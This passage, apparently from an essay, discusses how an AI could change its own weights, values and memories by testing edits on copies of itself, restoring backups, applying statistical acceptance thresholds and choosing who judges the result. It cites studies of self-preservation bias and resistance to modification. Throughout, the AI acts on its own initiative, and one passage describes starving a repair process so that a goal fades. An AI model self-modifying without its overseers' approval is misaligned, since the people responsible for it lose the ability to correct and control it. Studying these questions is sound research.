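If repair removes half each time, the number after repair never exceeds c. If it removes only a tenth, the limit is 9c. A system that lost the goal at 5c would then lose it after eight changes, even though no single change looked dangerous. An AI planning a series of edits could therefore protect its other values by leaving more time for repair between edits.

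The same repair hinders an AI that wants to lose a value. The most serious objection, from a reader's comment on the essay, is that the measure registers any movement away from the current goal, whether damage or justified revision. A mind that held a value deeply could therefore treat a correction as damage and restore the old value.

Goertzel's own account suggests that an AI could get around this by depriving repair of the resources for which it competes with the mind's other work, which would let a goal fade. But the memories that support a disposition may also support things the AI wants to keep, in which case it would face the original dilemma again.

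Goertzel's theory fits agents with long-term memory better than it fits a language model alone. The goals he describes as bolted on to present systems are mostly instructions and rewards, whereas a trained disposition is in the weights. If the disposition survives an edit to the weights, the likely reason is redundancy, because a network with fixed weights does not repair itself. Goertzel believes that his OmegaClaw agents, whose memories guide their actions, can possess goals, but he had not yet measured this in any of them.

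### Copies, backups and paired tests

An AI with access to its weights can try out a change on a copy of itself, compare the two on the same problems and then return to the earlier version. A person cannot do this with their brain, so the dilemma is less severe than a comparison with brain surgery would suggest.

Backups can matter even more than tests. In the example above, missed damage lasts for the whole period. Suppose instead that the AI notices the damage after a fifth of that time and restores its old weights. It then loses 100 units to the damage and 80 to the disposition, which returns with the old weights. Even if the tests caught no damage beforehand, the expected loss from retraining falls from 110 to 78, well below the loss from keeping the disposition.

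A backup has to include everything that changed. Tallam also let the model store memories while it had the decisive self-description, then restored the original, cautious one. The score for how decisively it gave advice fell only from 7.0 to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained. Erasing the new memories too would have returned the model to its starting state, since the unmodified version had none. This was a small test with one model as the judge, but it shows that an AI would have to restore its weights, instructions and memories together. It would also lose whatever it had learned in the meantime.

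Tests need enough cases to distinguish a real improvement from luck. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes two conditions for accepting a change. The first is that the measured improvement must be at least 2ε + τ, where the old and new measured error rates could each be wrong by up to ε. The true improvement is then at least τ. The second condition limits the system's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it could fit. The paper proves that an agent that keeps increasing its capacity in order to perform better can lose the ability to learn reliably from limited data. An AI that only changes the weights of a fixed network does not increase its capacity in this sense, so the first condition matters more to it.

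By a standard statistical bound, about 1,200 test cases are enough to be 95% confident that the measurements of the original model and ten edited versions are all within 5 points of the true values, provided the AI chooses the edits before seeing the results. The rule would then require a measured gain of at least 10 points, whereas the paired test that Fan and colleagues used could detect a smaller gain.

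If the AI designs new edits in response to test results, it can end up overfitting to the tests. Under Wang and colleagues' guarantee, it can reuse a test set if it fixed the thresholds and the range of possible changes in advance. For a network with billions of weights, however, the guarantee would require more test cases than the network has weights, so the AI would need fresh tests.

### Who judges the edit

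Tests cover only what someone thought to measure. An AI that had trained away its flattery might check its mathematics, its refusals and its honesty, and never discover that it had stopped encouraging nervous beginners. In the worked comparison, such undetected damage lowers k. The AI could estimate k by deliberately damaging copies of itself and counting how often its tests detected the damage, but it would only inflict the kinds of damage it had thought of.

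The disposition may also influence what the AI counts as damage. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* that an AI will use its current preferences to choose its future ones. An AI that kept making overconfident predictions would want to correct the fault, because bad predictions hinder almost any goal. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would see no reason to correct that desire, because having it leads to more such cheesecakes. They add that an AI might remove its curiosity once it could calculate the value of new information directly.

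However, language models learn from human writing and may have absorbed human standards for judging themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models revised their own prompts in 54 experiments. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of each model's runs and sometimes lasted through 100 or more changes. No model developed values that favoured deception or harm. But each model judged its changes with the same weights throughout, which alone could explain why the values were so stable.

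When an AI edits its own weights, it can change the standard it uses to judge the result. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes changes to a rule, to the mechanism that controls rules and to the criterion for evaluating them, and points out that a system can make any of these changes blindly. An edit aimed at flattery could therefore also alter what the AI counts as flattery. If the AI was satisfied with the result, the edit might have worked, or the AI might no longer mind flattering people.

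Some evidence suggests that models do not judge changes to themselves neutrally. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would recommend replacing a deployed system with a better one, casting the same model first as the deployed system and then as the proposed replacement. It measured bias by how often a model recommended keeping the deployed system when cast as that system, but replacing it when cast as the replacement. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2% better. From Salib's argument, we would expect more resistance to a far superior replacement, although this test concerned performance, not conflicting goals.

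A model's description of itself can also affect its answers. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on statements about what they were, and some of the models then rejected changes to themselves more often. A self-description can have this effect even if it contains no goals. The models made these choices in imagined scenarios, without access to their own weights.

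Backups help only if the edited AI is willing to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare harmful self-modification to drug addiction, in which some people take a step they later can't or won't reverse. The AI can guard against this by letting its unedited version decide whether to keep the edit, as Fan and colleagues' model did when it edited a copy of itself, but the unedited version still has the disposition the AI rejects.

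The AI could let both versions judge the edit and examine the cases where they disagree. This would expose faults that only one of them has. To find faults they share, the AI would need a judge with a different history, such as a person or a model from another developer. It would also have to commit to accepting that judge's verdict before seeing it, because the disposition could influence its decision afterwards.
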